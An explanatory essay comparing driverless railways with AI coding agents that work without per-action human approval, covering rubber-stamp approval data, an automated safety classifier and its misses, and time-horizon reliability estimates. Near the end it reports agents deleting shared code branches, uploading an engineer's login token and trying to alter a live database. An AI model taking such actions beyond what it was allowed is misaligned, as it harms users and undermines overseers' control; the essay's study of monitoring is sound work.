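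The weak point was dealing with a train after it stopped. In May 2024, a train sent to recover a broken-down driverless train ran into it, damaging three locomotives and 22 wagons but injuring nobody. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reports that Rio Tinto suspended a procedure called "on-site override" during the investigation, but maintained that AutoHaul itself was safe.

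AutoHaul's budget trouble is only moderate evidence that open lines are harder to automate. AutoHaul was the first system of its kind, and iTnews partly blames software problems for its delays. RATP, by contrast, bought a type of system that other metros already used. Rio Tinto's own driverless trucks and drills, which work inside mines where the company controls who enters, may be a better comparison. iTnews reports that the trains proved far more difficult than the trucks and drills.

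### Why main-line trains keep their drivers

Ordinary main lines are more open than the Pilbara, and their trains carry passengers. In 2026, European railways were still developing specifications for grades 3 and 4 on these lines and preparing demonstrations, including one on a regional line. The encyclopedia article *Automatic train operation* describes fully automated main-line trains as an area of research.

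Level crossings are a large part of the problem. *Introducing Automated Obstacle Detection to British Level Crossings* counts more than 6,000 in Britain, over 100 times as many as AutoHaul had to guard, and calls them the largest single risk to the railway. Two Australian collisions suggest that detectors would help more when a vehicle is stuck on a crossing than when it fails to stop. In August 2025, an express carrying about 300 passengers hit a truck in Brisbane that had been stuck on a crossing for almost five minutes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Truck became stuck on level crossing prior to passenger train collision* (2026). Scanners linked to the train's brakes would probably have prevented that collision. They would have been much less useful in 2024, when a truck failed to stop at a crossing and the Ghan, a long-distance passenger train, hit it.

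Both trains had drivers, so keeping a driver aboard does not prevent such collisions. The driver is more useful afterwards, when somebody has to check on the passengers and decide whether the train can move. Controllers could do some of this through cameras, but in remote areas the nearest staff may be hours away.

Trespassers make stopping less practical as a fallback. The Office of Rail and Road does not allow a train to continue in unattended mode when controllers know that somebody is on the track. That rule is workable in a sealed tunnel, but on a long line with low fences it could stop trains every day, and each stopped train would block those behind it.

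Main lines also carry a mix of fast trains, local trains and freight, often run by different companies. Platform doors are hard to fit where trains have their doors in different places. A railway would have to equip every company's trains with compatible controls, or let driverless and ordinary trains share the track for decades. RATP found it difficult to run both kinds together for even 13 months.

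Railways support the rival account, in which the cost of removing the supervisor depends mainly on the operating domain and the fallback. That cost is fairly low in a closed tunnel where a train can stop safely, and it rises as more people and vehicles can reach the track and stopping becomes more dangerous. A main-line railway can close its crossings and fence its track, or it can fit its trains with software that recognises people, which would require much of the evidence robotaxi companies must collect. Either would be expensive, and the saving per passenger would be small because one driver already moves several hundred people.

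## AI agents that work without step-by-step approval

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A metro operator can keep people off the track, but an office cannot keep everything an agent might damage out of its files, databases and email. A person can supervise an agent by approving each action or by checking the finished work. Supervisors who approve each action have been easy to remove, mostly because they caught few errors. Those who check the finished work are proving much harder to replace.

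### Three ways to supervise an agent

| Setting | What the person does | Errors the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Accepts or refuses every command before it runs | Any error visible in a single command |
| Review the result | Checks the finished work before anyone uses it | Errors in the work, but not side effects such as a sent message |
| Let the agent run | Steps in if the agent asks or something looks wrong | Errors the person happens to notice |

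Many programmers combine these settings. They let an agent run commands freely, then review its code before adding it to a product.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before most actions unless the user changed the settings. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each action to stepping in when they saw a problem, so an error now went through if they were not watching.

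Approving every command also takes time. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that approval becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Someone with five agents that each ask once a minute would have 12 seconds to answer each request.

### What the approver was worth

Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands when they approve an AI agent's actions, and *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises the results. Paid testers did coding tasks in an isolated environment, and partway through, researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. Other supervisors' attention declines in much the same way.

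Anthropic used a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action, for the same job. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The last column shows the harm-rate model's result for each checker.

| Checker | Dangerous commands missed | Improvement the agent would need to do without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 86% | 1.2-fold |
| Testers, after more than 50 requests | 95% | 1.05-fold |
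| Classifier | 11% | 9-fold |

Removing the human approver would therefore raise harm by only about 16%, and replacing them with the classifier would cut it to about an eighth. The harm-rate model predicts a small increase like this when a supervisor misses nearly everything.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files, since a mistake in a test environment would not affect them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. Still, its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for further review, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved severe unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

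Users approved 97% of individual requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. People may think harder about a whole plan than about one command, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026, announcing the change in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It could do this with only a blog post because no regulator has to approve how an office worker supervises a program, whereas an airline would need years of evidence to remove a pilot.

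*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account of the system, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic warns against using the classifier in place of careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

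False alarms are a smaller problem for these agents than for cars, because an agent that stops in the middle of a task wastes some time but does not block a street. The classifier blocked about one harmless action in 250, and the agent usually found another way to do the task. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user.

### Time horizons

The classifier looks for dangerous actions but does not check whether the work is correct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how often agents complete tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The time horizon is a measure of task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than the person would.

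METR tests each model on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of all five-hour tasks, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. Anthropic compared its usage data with an earlier METR figure of five hours and suggested that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. Given that failure rate, users may have been right to keep checking.

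METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants a 99% horizon therefore has to extrapolate.

### From 50% to 99.9%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do so. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of H:

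chance of success = (1/2)^(t/H)

Rearranging this gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability s:

t = H × log₂(1/s)

For s = 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145, so a 27-hour horizon shrinks to 23 minutes. At 99.9%, it shrinks to 2.3 minutes.

Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. Hamilton's model has one more number, k:

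chance of success = (1/2)^((t/H)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. For AI agents, k is about 0.6, so they succeed more often than the first model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and less often on shorter ones. The table applies both models to a 27-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
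| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

Published 80% horizons fit a declining failure rate better than a constant one. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Given that 50% horizon, a constant failure rate predicts 44 minutes at 80%, and the declining rate predicts 21.

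The decline may occur partly because agents can notice and repair their mistakes, and a long task gives them more time to do so. In the constant-rate model, every error is final. Another possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails some tasks because it lacks a particular skill will probably fail short tasks of that kind too.

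The bottom two rows of the table are unreliable. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Shortening a task from 23 minutes to 2.3 may therefore improve reliability very little, whereas Ord's original model predicts a tenfold cut in failures.

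The 27-hour estimate is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### A nine every year

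Agents could become highly reliable within a few years if their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given reliability, keeps doubling quickly. With a constant failure rate, each added nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, for example) shortens the horizon about tenfold. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in 12 months, so agents would gain one nine a year on tasks of a given length. That would be a faster "march of nines" than self-driving cars have made.

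With k at 0.6, each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon 46-fold, and regaining that length takes 20 months. An agent with a 27-hour horizon today would succeed on 99.9% of one-hour tasks in about 17 months under the first model and in a little over three years under the second.

Both estimates depend on the trend continuing and holding at high reliability. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. But going from 50% to 80% reliability cuts failures only by a factor of 2.5, while each added nine cuts them by a factor of 10, so this is weak evidence about the third nine (99.9%).

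### Success rates in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Agents do worse at ordinary work, which is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but failed 75% of those that involved writing code to run one.

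*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas the extrapolation gives almost 27 hours for the best models on 1 September. Some of that gap may come from converting benchmark scores into hours, or from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could have done. But the shorter horizons come from the companies' own estimates and are far too short for an agent to do a morning's work unsupervised.

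The OpenAI figures are further evidence against a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 52 minutes, more than four times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Other evaluations found similar limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

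### Reviewing the finished work

A person who doesn't know which tasks an agent got wrong has to check every one. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's version takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failure by hand. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, each task takes an average of 2.1 hours of human work, about a quarter of it checking. At 99%, the average falls to 32 minutes, of which 30 are checking. The better the agent becomes, the more a company can save by removing the reviewer. Similarly, a self-driving taxi company saves little until it removes the safety driver.

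One software company has partly done so. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers.

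| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

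The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the missing reviews had probably been catching few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the share doesn't include undetected security flaws. With three times as many changes, the same share also means three times as many reversals. The company's spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, so it saved less than the increase in output suggests.

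AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

### Mistakes that can be undone

A supervisor has much more time to catch a mistake in software than on the road. An agent can work on a separate copy of a program while a version control system keeps every earlier state, so a reviewer who finds a bad change the next morning can still stop it from doing harm. Anthropic's automated check therefore lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier.

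Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is too late for payments, deletions without a backup and sent messages. Anthropic's log of past incidents describes agents that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to alter a live database. A company can cancel a leaked token, but it may not know whether someone has already copied it.

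A company can limit the agent's operating domain to actions whose mistakes are reversible, letting it work freely there and requiring approval for the rest. If one action in 100 is irreversible, a user would see ten requests in a session of 1,000 actions, and would probably read them more carefully. But fewer requests may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request would probably also have to explain what the command will do.

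The boundary is also easy to misjudge. A delete command that is harmless in a test copy can be disastrous in a live database, and Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test one among the main causes of dangerous actions by agents. A company can reduce this risk by denying the agent access to the live database, much as RATP put doors between its passengers and the track.

### Evidence that expires with the model

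Counting trials without a failure is easier for agents than for cars, because a company can run many copies of an agent at once on the same task. Deciding which tasks the count applies to is difficult. An agent that succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another has no single failure rate for "office work", because its average depends on which tasks people give it.

A company could instead remove the reviewer only from tasks where the agent always succeeds, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. But METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds all six times could still have a failure rate of up to 39%. The company would need far more evidence for each kind of task.

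A firm may not have time to establish an agent's reliability before a newer model comes out. To show 99.9% reliability by the rule of three, a firm that gives an agent 20 similar tasks a day would need 150 working days without a failure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The firm could keep using the old model, but it would give up the improvements in the new one. If it switched, it would have to decide, as Waymo does after a software change, how much the old evidence still counts.

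Rerunning stored tasks on each new model is faster, and it works for the same reason that developers can test medical software on old mammograms. METR still needs at least one or two weeks per model and skips some releases. The stored tasks also become too easy. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable, and added longer tasks for its November update.

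AI companies can collect evidence from real use much faster than their customers can. A developer whose users run thousands of sessions a day could see 3,000 similar tasks within hours of a release. But the developer learns about a failure only if somebody checks the work or reports the damage, so removing the reviewers would also remove much of the evidence that could show they were no longer needed.
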